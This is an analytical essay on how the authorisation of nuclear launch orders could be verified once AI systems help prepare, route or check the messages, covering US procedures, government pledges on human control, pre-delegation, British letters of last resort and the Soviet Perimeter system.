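# Verifying human authorisation of nuclear launch orders when AI systems handle the messages

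## How a launch order travels and where AI could enter

Verifying human authorisation of a nuclear launch order means showing, with evidence that others can check, that the order came from a person entitled to give it. A crew in a missile bunker or a submarine needs this evidence before acting. Investigators would need it afterwards to establish who gave the command, and a rival state might want it as reassurance that no machine can start a war on its own. Crews have relied on codes, sealed cards and locks for decades. AI adds a newer difficulty, because armed forces want it to sort sensor data, prepare options and pick routes for messages. Several governments have promised that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but none has shown how anyone could check that promise.

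Much of this subject depends on the difference between authentication and authorisation. Authentication checks that a message is unaltered and came from a holder of the right secret, so a message sent with a stolen code could pass. Authorisation is permission to use a weapon, given by the person or office entitled to give it. Neither amounts to a human decision, which is a choice by an identified person who understood the order and could have refused.

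Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn leaders, carry orders and control nuclear weapons. The American system has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the system's requirement as "always/never", meaning that crews must always be able to carry out a President's launch order and no weapon may ever go off without one. These two demands conflict because every check that stops a false order is also another point where a true one can fail.

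### From warning to launch

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes launch scenarios in which the military wakes the President from those in which the President wakes the military. Knight-Boyle (2025) uses this distinction in *All the King's Weapons* to organise a detailed account of the American launch process. Two of the main sources for that account are Robert Kehler, a general who once commanded US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, and Greg Weaver, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Joint Staff.

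Cold War planners designed the system for a case in which the military alerts the President to an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor almost at once, and ground radars can identify long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes four steps. Sensors report an event, analysts combine the reports with intelligence, staff check the warning against automated displays and by voice with the sensor sites, and a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. The process uses two sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is less likely to mislead everyone. The assessment then goes to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference line. A President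 short of time could order a launch before the radars had confirmed the satellite warning.

Officially, advisers brief the President on whether nuclear weapons would achieve the objective and on the diplomatic and legal consequences, and the President may consult allies if the crisis permits. Former officials Kehler and Weaver told Knight-Boyle that officials first hold an emergency conference to work out what is happening, and more senior people join as the situation looks worse. Once the President wants to discuss nuclear options, it becomes a nuclear decision conference under the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the Chairman takes part to authenticate the President's orders and ensure that the President is "fully informed", according to a separate Congressional Research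 Service briefing on launch authority.

All this may have to happen very quickly. Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines close to the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after the time needed for the mechanical steps, the President would have less than ten minutes to listen and choose. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly holds secure communications equipment and a list of prepared strike options. The President can also ask STRATCOM for a new option, but planners can prepare only small strikes quickly, and lawyers still review them.

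To give the order, the President must first prove their identity to the officers on the line, using a code on a plastic card nicknamed the "biscuit". The code only identifies the President and does not launch weapons, contrary to a common belief. The command centre then turns the order into a short coded message to the forces, called an emergency action message. It is reportedly about 150 characters long and includes the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and codes that unlock the weapons. Staff could send it within a minute of hearing the President's decision.

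Published accounts disagree about who writes that message, and so about where a human choice becomes formatted text. Knight-Boyle says the Pentagon's command centre writes it. Cortino and Murphy say STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska supplies emergency action messages to silos, bombers and submarines, and in an older description of submarine procedure, STRATCOM's generals draft the order. Perhaps either centre can do it, which would make sense in a system that must survive the loss of one of them.

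That older description comes from a book by Douglas Waller, which the nuclear policy scholar Jeffrey Lewis quotes in *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). A machine at the National Security Agency stamps the same random characters on two cards and seals both in foil before anyone can read them. One card goes aboard the submarine and STRATCOM keeps the other. To send an order, STRATCOM opens its card and copies the code into the message. The officers aboard then open their card and compare the codes. The President's card carries a different code, so a commander who opened the submarine's card early would still not have the code that identifies the President.

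Launching the missiles takes several people. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, who check the order, enter the plan number, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. Each crew's key turn counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer take a firing key from a safe, and the launch reportedly needs four people. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles could launch after about fifteen minutes, but neither can be recalled after launch.

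Official documents cover the two ends of this chain much better than the middle, where authentication happens. The Department of Defense has published the warning steps, the requirement for presidential authorisation and much about the safety of the weapons. Public information about the contents of the message and the handling of the sealed codes comes from former officials, journalists and outside analysts. Even in a briefing for Congress, the Congressional Research Service writes "reportedly" when describing the President's card.

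### One person decides, several people check

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020) states, "Only the President can authorize the use of nuclear weapons." It distinguishes nuclear command from conventional command by its centralised control and execution. The President does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. This authority rests on the President's constitutional role as commander in chief and on a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948 and the Department of Defense reaffirmed in 2024.

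Military law obliges officers to refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service judges that doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. Kehler says that if a President called the command centre without warning, the officers there would have time to ask what was going on and bring in advisers. These are expectations about how people would behave, and they are a weak legal basis for a veto. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's conduct, told officers to come to him or to Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Knight-Boyle points out that the officers would have had no obligation to follow Schlesinger's instruction.

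Two-person rules apply below the President, who needs no one else's agreement to order a launch. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two certified people who understand the task to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) gives the rule's purpose as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Officers compare codes and turn keys in pairs for the same reason. The missile crews' vote prevents a single rogue crew from launching, but it gives officers little power to block a launch order. Votes from two of a squadron's five crews are enough, so the missiles could still launch even if six of the ten officers refused.

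Accounts differ on whether a launch physically requires the President's code. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs under Bill Clinton, wrote in a memoir that the codes went missing for months around 2000 and that a launch without them would have been impossible. Lewis doubts this in the Arms Control Wonk post. In Lewis's view, the code shows the next people down the chain that the order is lawful, while the codes that unlock weapons are held elsewhere. Senior officials who acted together without the President would be exceeding their authority, but they would be stopped mainly by other people's objections. A government review at the end of the Cold War came to a similar view: "Loyal and capable personnel compose the most important layer" of protection. If Lewis is right, the President's codes serve as evidence that an order is lawful, and their value depends on a person being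 there to judge that evidence.

### Keys, hashes, tags and signatures

Cryptography can do mathematically what the matching cards sealed in foil do physically, and a few of its terms recur in this subject. A key is a secret number that controls a cryptographic operation, not the metal key that a launch officer turns. A hash is a short fingerprint of a record, which changes if any part of the record changes. An authentication tag is a short value that the sender computes from the message and a secret shared with the receiver, who repeats the calculation and compares the results. A digital signature needs no shared secret. Only the holder of a private key can make one, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

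Public descriptions of the American chain do not specify which of these methods protect its messages. Each method provides evidence that a text is connected to a secret, but much less evidence about the state of mind of whoever held the secret.

### Four points where AI could enter

AI mediation means any use of an AI system to draft, route, filter, summarise or check messages between sensors, leaders and forces. Whether it already exists depends partly on what counts as AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner say that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades, and are concerned only about newer kinds of model. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, found no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3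 systems or its formal decision procedures. His finding is hard to reconcile with public statements by serving officers. At a symposium earlier that year, Major General Ty Neuman, the planning chief of the Air Force command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). The difference may be between ambitions and actual programmes. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who write on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work had not stopped.

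AI has come closest to the chain at its beginning, where staff prepare warnings and options. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said that the command was developing AI-enabled tools to support decisions under human leadership. A month later he gave a modest example, in which STRATCOM would answer a President's request with options in a couple of minutes instead of the couple of hours it now needs. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes at length his March 2025 testimony, in which he asked for data scientists and pointed to opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", suggesting that the plan was at an early stage. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has already relied on AI outside the nuclear system, for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations, notably against Iran. Shanahan thinks this indirect route deserves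 the most attention, because conventional intelligence feeds nuclear assessments and a leader might never learn that a model had influenced them.

AI could next enter when staff turn the President's decision into a formatted order. There seems to be no public report of an AI system doing this, or of a plan for one, and the case for it looks weak if people can already do the job in a minute. It is more plausible that AI tools would help write the strike plan, which the emergency action message identifies and the crews load by number. Cotton's wish for faster options suggests this might happen during a crisis. If it did, a human could write every character of the message and the crews would still load a plan that a machine had largely drafted.

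Neuman has advocated using AI for routing and filtering, imagining a system that would work out the fastest and most secure path from the President to the forces when signals are "going in 100 different directions" and an enemy may have compromised some of them. Neuman expects that a human operator will not be able to tell which signals are compromised, but still wants a human in the loop to "make sure that the data that’s being transmitted is exactly right". These two positions are compatible only if the human checks the content and leaves the path to the machine, and an operator who cannot judge the path cannot easily notice that the system has delayed a message or failed to deliver it. These uses of AI are only under discussion so far, but work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity does appear to be under way. Scharre and Depp mention it as an area of continuing progress, without giving details.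 Software that looks for intruders on a network may also affect which traffic gets through, so this defensive work could introduce filtering even if nobody intended to automate the delivery of orders.

The last step is checking the order when it arrives. In the submarine procedure that Arms Control Wonk described in 2010, two people compare the codes by eye. Lewis suggests they do so because a computer making the comparison could be hacked. Nothing on the public record suggests that an AI system has since taken over this comparison or that anyone plans for one to do so, but secrecy is greatest at this step, so the absence of reports is weak evidence. Modern American warheads have a related safeguard. Under the Department of Defense's design rules, arming one requires a signal of human intent that a person must enter and the weapon may not store.

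### What governments have promised

Several nuclear-armed states have made public commitments about human control. The table lists each promise separately from its scope, because the scope varies more. The texts come from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), with fuller wording for Section 1638 from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Who | The promise | What it applies to |
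|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US, UK and France, in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | "maintain human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "maintain human control" | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act | AI "should not compromise" | "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the validation of communication from command authorities" and "positive human actions in execution" of the President's decisions |
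| February 2026 | India, at the Conference on Disarmament | "will remain under human control" | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | US, in its national report for the NPT review conference | "retain – in all cases – a human ‘in the loop’" | "informing and executing the President’s decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment" |
| 2026 | Russia, in its national report for the same conference (machine translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | "the field of nuclear weapons" |

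The 2022 wording covers more than the decision itself. "Informing" includes preparing warnings and options, and "executing" includes drafting, routing and checking the order, so the wording covers all four entry points. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed covers only the decision. A state could let AI write the warning, format the order, carry it and verify it on arrival without breaking that commitment, as long as a human made the decision. India's formula also covers only decisions, but it includes decisions about nuclear weapons other than whether to use them.

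The 2022 text is broad, but the word "critical" is open to interpretation. Choosing the radio path for a launch order seems critical to executing it, so under that text a human should control the choice, which Neuman thinks humans cannot make. A government that wanted to use the software could call routing a technical matter rather than a critical action. The Biden administration used the same phrase, "all actions critical to", in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The Trump administration's May 2026 version drops those words and adds "in all cases". This could make the pledge stricter or leave unclear which steps need a human, or it may only be a drafting change.

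The phrase "in the loop" does not settle the question either. The Pentagon's 2012 definition concerns weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can only step in to stop an automated action. Neither idea fits a program that summarises intelligence or chooses a satellite link, where there is no target to approve. Shanahan notes that the 2022 paper does not mention AI, and also records that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained the same commitment on nuclear weapons, but that the published version left it out.

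Section 1638 is the only text in the table that specifically mentions checking messages. In it, Congress names the validation of communication from command authorities, which is the step at which a crew decides whether to believe an order. But the provision is a statement of policy about what AI should not compromise. As worded, it would allow an AI system to validate messages if the safeguard kept its integrity, and it does not specify how to measure that integrity.

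Russia's 2026 statement is the hardest to interpret, and the English version is an unofficial machine translation, so little can be concluded from its exact words. Russia has also objected to terms that an agreement would probably need. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. Cortino and Murphy report that the United States, in its submission to a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, also criticised the phrase "human in the loop" for obscuring more than it explains.

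No legal framework binds any nuclear-armed state to the principle. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits on how AI tools may be used in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce the principle. For now each government interprets its own wording, and none of these texts addresses whether a rival could check the result.

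## What counts as a human decision to launch

Governments can promise human control of nuclear weapons and mean quite different things by it, because the sentence "a human authorised this launch" runs together at least six claims:

1. Authenticity: the message is intact and came from someone who holds the right key.
2. Entitlement: the key-holder was the person entitled to decide.
3. Personal act: that person, not software, performed the act that gave the order.
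4. Understanding: the person knew which order they were approving.
5. Freedom to refuse: the person could have declined to give it.
6. Lawfulness and competence: the order was lawful, and a competent mind made it.

Authentication shows only that a launch order is genuine. Authorisation also requires that whoever gave the order was entitled to give it. For the launch to count as a human decision, a person must also have acted personally, understood what they were doing and been free to refuse. Whether the decision was lawful or competent is a separate question, since a President who is drunk or wrong about the law can still make an entirely human choice.

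Each claim can be true while the next is false. Suppose a leader approves launch orders on a secure tablet. If an aide steals the tablet and its code and sends an order, the message is authentic, but the aide had no right to make the decision. If the leader still has the tablet but engineers have set it to approve any request left unanswered for two minutes, the key belongs to the right person, but software approved the order.

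A leader who presses the button personally may still mistake a real order for a drill, or a drill for a real order. Leonid Brezhnev seems to have feared such a mistake in 1972. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, cite a Soviet general's recollection that Brezhnev, who had to push a button in a command exercise, "trembled" and asked the defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" Another leader might fully understand the order but give it only because a general is threatening them with a gun. A leader who is well informed and under no pressure might still be delusional, or might order the destruction of a city for no military purpose.

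A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. For example, a President who has lost the code card can still make a free, informed and lawful choice to launch, but no crew would accept the order.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering was training in California to become a missile launch officer. He was satisfied with the checks that stop one crew member from launching alone. But when the class discussed a pre-emptive strike, he noticed that the course didn't cover any checks on the President. He asked the instructor about this afterwards, and the instructor asked him to put the question in writing. The best source for what he asked is *Nukes* (2017), a Radiolab radio documentary in which Hering reads from a letter written at the time.

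In the letter, Hering described "a degree of doubt in my mind" about whether an "invalid, unlawful order" might one day lead to a launch. He promised to turn the key if ordered, but objected to having to "assign blind faith values to my judgment of one man, the President". A better-known version appears in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, where Hering asks how to know that an order "came from a sane president". The passages he read on air do not include the word "sane". They mention the President's "health, personality and political considerations", and concern law as much as mental health.

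The Air Force removed Hering from the course about six days before graduation and, after two years of appeals, forced him to retire. Its officers said that a launch officer did not need to know the answer to his question. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), Hering said he did need to know, "because I am a human being".

The head of Strategic Air Command, General Russell Dougherty, left a different account, which Radiolab found and read to Hering. In Dougherty's version, Hering kept promising to turn the key and then adding conditions, such as that he believed the order was legal or a launch was a moral necessity. Hering told Radiolab that this was false. To judge the President's order at the console, as in Dougherty's version, an officer would need evidence of lawfulness and competence that no crew could weigh in two minutes. By his own account, Hering wanted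 only an assurance that somebody higher up had checked. A government could give that assurance without letting crews debate their orders, as long as such a check existed.

Judging by what William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, told Radiolab, there is still no check on a President's decision to launch. Wellerstein (2017), a historian who helped make the Radiolab programme, points out in *The President and the Bomb, Part III* that people who handle nuclear weapons must pass medical and continuing reliability checks, and he knows of no equivalent for the President. He worries more about a rash order from a President who seems lucid than about an obviously deranged one, which officers would probably find some way to avoid carrying out.

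There is a serious case for leaving crews without an answer. Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if an adversary doubts that crews will respond. Kurtz (2024) argues in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?* that the integrity of the armed forces is protection enough. Wellerstein had already rejected this kind of argument as "just hoping things will break in a way that would be convenient". Timing also weakens Kurtz's argument. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, told the Durango Herald that the order reaches the senior commander and the launch crews at the same time. A commander who thought it illegal could order them to stop, "but it would be too late".

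Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University have proposed that two officials check any order for a nuclear first strike, according to VINnews. The Secretary of Defense would certify that the order was valid and authentic, and the Attorney General would certify that it was legal. These checks would cover authenticity, entitlement and lawfulness but not the President's competence, although the President would have to persuade two people, who might notice if something was wrong. The rule would not apply to retaliation, because Betts and Waxman did not want to delay a response to an attack in progress.

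### What an American warhead requires

Weapons designers had to settle a narrower question, which was what a warhead should require before it could detonate. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a textbook by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives the American rule as "authorization, environment, intent". All three conditions must hold:

- Authorization: the President or a lawful successor must have authorised the use of the weapon.
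- Environment: the weapon must have sensed the physical conditions of its route to a target. A missile warhead must experience weightlessness, for example, and an artillery shell must experience thousands of times the force of gravity. Soldiers carry demolition charges to their targets by hand, so those weapons have a special container instead.
- Intent: the officer commanding the aircraft, ship or other unit must unambiguously command the weapon's use. Aircraft crews typically enter a six-digit code, and missile crews turn keys.

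The authorization condition requires that whoever orders a launch is entitled to do so. Early weapons tested this with a four-digit code, which could establish only that someone had entered the right digits. That person must be entitled if only entitled people have the code, but this may not be true. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack.

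The environment condition covers none of the six claims. It protects against accidents and some kinds of misuse, because a bomb in a warehouse or on a lorry has never been weightless and so fails the condition. The intent condition covers a personal act, but by the officer rather than the President. No part of the rule covers understanding, freedom to refuse, or lawfulness and competence. If a delusional President sent a correctly coded order and frightened officers obeyed it, a warhead on its way to the target would meet all three conditions.

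A personal act is also poor evidence of understanding, even when several people perform it. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. The warheads were missing for 36 hours. According to Anderson's chapter, the people who should have noticed included the handlers in the storage area, the ground crew, the control centre and the plane's navigator. Some skipped their checks, and others did them without looking properly. Anderson attributes this to people relaxing when they know others are checking too. Officers could relax in the same way if they confirm a machine's output many times a day and almost always find it correct.

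### Orders given in advance

Hering was thinking of a President who decides at the time of the launch. Nuclear states have also planned for a leader who is dead or out of contact. One way is to give the order, or permission for it, beforehand.

The United States used pre-delegation, which means giving commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach the President. President Eisenhower approved the principle in May 1957, and officials revised the detailed instructions until 1960. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the attacks that could trigger the permission, including a nuclear attack on the United States, a missile launch against it from a submarine, and a "major assault", nuclear or not, on large American forces abroad. The permission lasted only until the commander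 could reach the President or a successor.

Eisenhower was concerned that commanders might assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", and tightened the wording several times. He also wanted a senior defence official to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. Records published by the National Security Archive show that he did not want the commanders to pass the authority further down without specific approval. By some accounts Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, did so anyway, because his headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington.

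Pre-delegation transfers the human decision to a different person. The commander acts personally, understands the order and may decline to give it, since the instructions permitted a launch but did not require one. Entitlement is the weak point, because the commander is entitled to decide only if the right kind of emergency has really begun. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tried to address this in a related order, which historians have published as the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. It requires that a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", as "authenticated" by a set procedure. The commander therefore had to authenticate an event, which is much harder than authenticating a message.

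It is unclear whether any of Eisenhower's delegation of nuclear launch authority survives. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements did, and reported that the White House would not comment. The current doctrine that only the President can authorise nuclear use does not rule out such delegation, because a President who delegates has arguably authorised the use.

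Each British Prime Minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four nuclear-armed submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. As far as Forces News could establish, a letter can contain one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or join American or Australian command if possible. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the letter and the material that arms the missiles are in safes aboard the submarine, and the officers can fire if they agree to.

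A British launch of this kind would therefore involve several human choices at different times. A Prime Minister would have chosen the instruction, a commander would have concluded that the government was gone, and the officers would have agreed to act. If the instruction were to retaliate, the Prime Minister would have made most of the decision and left the commander to establish the facts. If the instruction were to use judgement, the commander would decide whether to launch.

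The Prime Minister's entitlement can also lapse while the letter is at sea. Naval Gazing (2026), a blog on naval history, recounts that one submarine left port shortly before Tony Blair took office in 1997. It carried a letter from John Major, the outgoing Prime Minister, which nobody could replace during the patrol. If the crew had needed to open it after Blair took office, they would have read a genuine instruction from someone who was no longer entitled to give one.

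The Soviet Union went furthest towards letting machines complete the launch, though the published accounts disagree about how far. Its system, known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand, uses rockets that carry radio transmitters. They fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order, so that the missiles can launch even if an attack has destroyed the usual command posts. The main dispute is about what makes the command rockets take off:

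- Blair's 1993 account draws on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system. The General Staff, the top military headquarters, activates a radio station in a crisis. Its equipment then watches for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff, and forms the launch order automatically. A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures".
- Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave an interview in 1992 that appears in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Korobushin said that sensors would trigger the launch with "no need for anyone to push a button", but that the system was switched off except in a crisis.
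- Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that Surikov's own team had designed the automatic trigger but that it "was never realized". According to Surikov, the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.
- Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, described two triggers for the same rockets. Leaders operate one of them directly. The other relies on sensors, and Rijmenants (2010), in *Dead Hand Revealed*, summarises Kataev as saying that it works only after leaders release a mechanism that otherwise prevents firing.
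- Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build Perimeter, told the journalist Thompson (2009) that the high command had rejected every fully automatic design. If there are explosions and all communications are broken, Yarynich said, the people in the bunker "can—I would like to underline can—launch".

These witnesses were recalling secret work years later, and Hines and colleagues wrote up the Korobushin and Surikov interviews from notes. Some of the disagreement may be about names, with "Dead Hand" meaning the automatic trigger to one person and the whole rocket system to another. That would not explain why Korobushin described the trigger as working when Surikov says Korobushin helped to stop it. However, every witness who says the system exists also says that people must switch it on.

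The accounts differ on what people do after that. If Korobushin was right, nobody acts between the sensors and the launch. In Yarynich's account a crew decides, although Thompson doubts that a soldier alone in a bunker, with a checklist and every sign that the country has been destroyed, would refuse. Blair's version is the hardest to classify because people do act, but if those acts are purely mechanical, the crew may be contributing no judgement.

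### Does approving the rule approve the launch?

A defender of such a system could argue that a human authorises the launch even if the last steps are automatic:

1. A person entitled to decide approved a conditional order, which was to launch if a certain condition was met.
2. A machine found that the condition was met.
3. Whoever approves a conditional order authorises what follows when its condition is met.
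4. Therefore a human authorised the launch.

The argument needs its third line to be valid, although it sounds complete without it. The second line also has a gap, because a machine can wrongly find that a condition is met. Suppose the leader ordered a launch if the country had suffered a nuclear attack. A launch after a false alarm would then fall outside the order, and no human would have authorised it. If the leader instead ordered a launch whenever the sensors reported an attack, the order would cover false alarms, and the leader would have approved some launches against a country that had not attacked. The Joint Chiefs' wording for the Atlantic commander contains both conditions, since it refers to an attack that has "in fact occurred" and to a procedure for authenticating it. It does not settle what the commander may do if the procedure gives the wrong answer.

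The main objection is to the third line. A decision to launch involves both choosing what conditions would justify a launch and judging that those conditions have been met. In an automatic system, the human does the first and the machine does the second. Yarynich seems to have regarded this as an advantage, telling Thompson, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." By his description, the leaders hand over part of the decision, so it is odd to say that they made all of it.

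Defenders can reply that every order rests on reported facts, since no leader sees the incoming missiles. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, an account of the Russian arsenal, describes the decision as depending on the detection of missile launches, and an American President would similarly rely on satellites and radar. If trusting a machine's report meant that a launch lacked human authorisation, nobody could ever authorise a launch in response to a warning, even after an hour of discussion.

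The reply is correct but incomplete, because a person who receives a report can also disbelieve it. In 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning bunker, correctly judged it a false alarm because he thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense. An automatic trigger gives nobody the chance to make that judgement. It is therefore important whether a person can still reject the machine's finding before it takes effect. Where nobody can, the argument depends entirely on the third line, and its plausibility depends on the delay, the chance to withdraw the order, and how much judgement the condition needs.

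The objection is much weaker when the delay is short. Suppose a President who has just heard a satellite warning orders a launch in ten minutes if radars confirm the warning. The President knows the crisis and the likely enemy, and little can change in that time. A Prime Minister who wrote a letter three years before an attack could not have known which country would attack or why. Perimeter should be closer to the President's case if officials switch it on only in a crisis, but a crisis can last a long time. Kataev told Hines and colleagues that the Central Committee's defence department had treated the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period", with someone on duty every night. If an order to switch on Perimeter stayed active for years under those conditions, it would hardly be a decision about a particular attack.

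The chance to withdraw an order matters because a leader who could cancel it but does not is, in a sense, still giving it. Eisenhower's permission ended when contact resumed, and the Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to warn bomber and other crews that they might be recalled. Missiles cannot be recalled after launch. Britain's letters and Perimeter take effect only when the leader is out of contact. A leader can change the order beforehand, but one who survived with a broken communications link could not stop it. In Thompson's description, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, if a line to the General Staff still works and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, Perimeter does not act, on the assumption that living officials can still give the order. This reduces the risk of a needless launch, but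 only if a line still works.

Where AI is concerned, the amount of judgement the condition requires matters most. A seismic threshold requires very little. Engineers can explain in advance what shaking would meet it, show the leader which past earthquakes would have done so, and combine it with readings from other sensors. The leader can then understand roughly which launches the order covers, including mistaken ones. When the interviewer from Hines and colleagues asked about earthquakes, Korobushin said only that the system was off. He did not claim that the sensors could distinguish an earthquake from an attack. Keeping the system off is a weak technical safeguard, but a leader could at least know about the risk before switching it on.

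If an AI system's estimate that an enemy intends to attack within the hour replaced the threshold, the system would have to weigh troop movements, intercepted messages, political speeches and much else, because no instrument measures intent. Its weighting would determine which situations led to a launch. A leader could see how the system had performed in exercises, but would not know which future situations they were approving. It might also be impossible to show later that the estimate was wrong, because the launch would prevent anyone from seeing whether the enemy would have attacked. A human would have approved the use of the system, but it would be misleading to say that a human understood and authorised that launch.

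Conditions that need judgement are acceptable when a person supplies the judgement at the time. A British commander told to use their own judgement faces a condition as open-ended as the AI system's, but the launch would still be a human decision because the commander would make it. Eisenhower's "major assault" also needed interpretation, which is presumably why it mattered that the commanders were of one mind. The argument from conditional orders is strongest where the rule is simple enough for the leader to have made the judgement in advance, and it seems sound for a short delay with a real chance to cancel. It is weakest where an AI system makes the judgement and nobody can intervene. The leader would still be responsible for installing such a system, but responsibility for a policy does not make the launch a human decision.

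### Who needs proof, and of what

No single body of evidence has to establish all six claims to everyone, because a launch crew, the state's own investigators and a rival state would examine the evidence at different times and for different reasons.

| Claim | Crew, within minutes | Investigators, afterwards | Rival state, in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Direct proof for this order | Proof for this order | Evidence that outsiders cannot forge orders |
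| Entitlement | Direct proof for this order | Proof, including any delegation | Evidence that officers cannot launch on their own authority |
| Personal act | Assurance from the procedure | Proof of who acted and what was automatic | Evidence that no launch can happen without a person |
| Understanding | Assurance from the procedure | Proof of what the person saw and knew | Some evidence about how leaders receive information |
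| Freedom to refuse | Assurance about the leader, and direct knowledge of their own position | Proof, probably from witnesses | Evidence that people can stop a launch |
| Lawfulness and competence | Assurance that someone has checked | A legal and medical judgement | Desirable, but not needed to show human control |

In the time available, a crew can check codes and little else. For the remaining claims, it relies on other people having followed procedures, which is the assurance Hering wanted about the President. Crews also have evidence that nobody else has, because they know whether they are free to refuse. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 believed that war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. *Nuclear Command and Control* recounts that the three senior officers aboard had to agree and that one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.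 By contrast, Blair told Radiolab that American launch officers learned to respond "almost like a Pavlovian dog".

Investigators would have more time and would need to examine all six claims, because legal responsibility could depend on any of them. A leader who had misread an order or acted under threat would be in a very different legal position from one who had acted freely. After an automatic launch, investigators would also need the rule the leader approved, the readings that met its condition, and the names of anyone who could have cancelled the launch.

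Britain would struggle to provide the first of these. In July 2026, Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence what options the letters contain and whether it would ever release old ones (*Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, 2026). The ministry replied that it held no information on either point and that nobody keeps a letter after a new one replaces it. The Cabinet Office, which administers the letters, had said in 2015 that it held none from earlier Prime Ministers. James Callaghan, who reluctantly favoured retaliation, appears to be the only former Prime Minister to have discussed the choice publicly, according to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*. If a submarine fired and was then lost with its letter, investigators might never find out whether the Prime Minister had ordered retaliation or the commander had chosen it.

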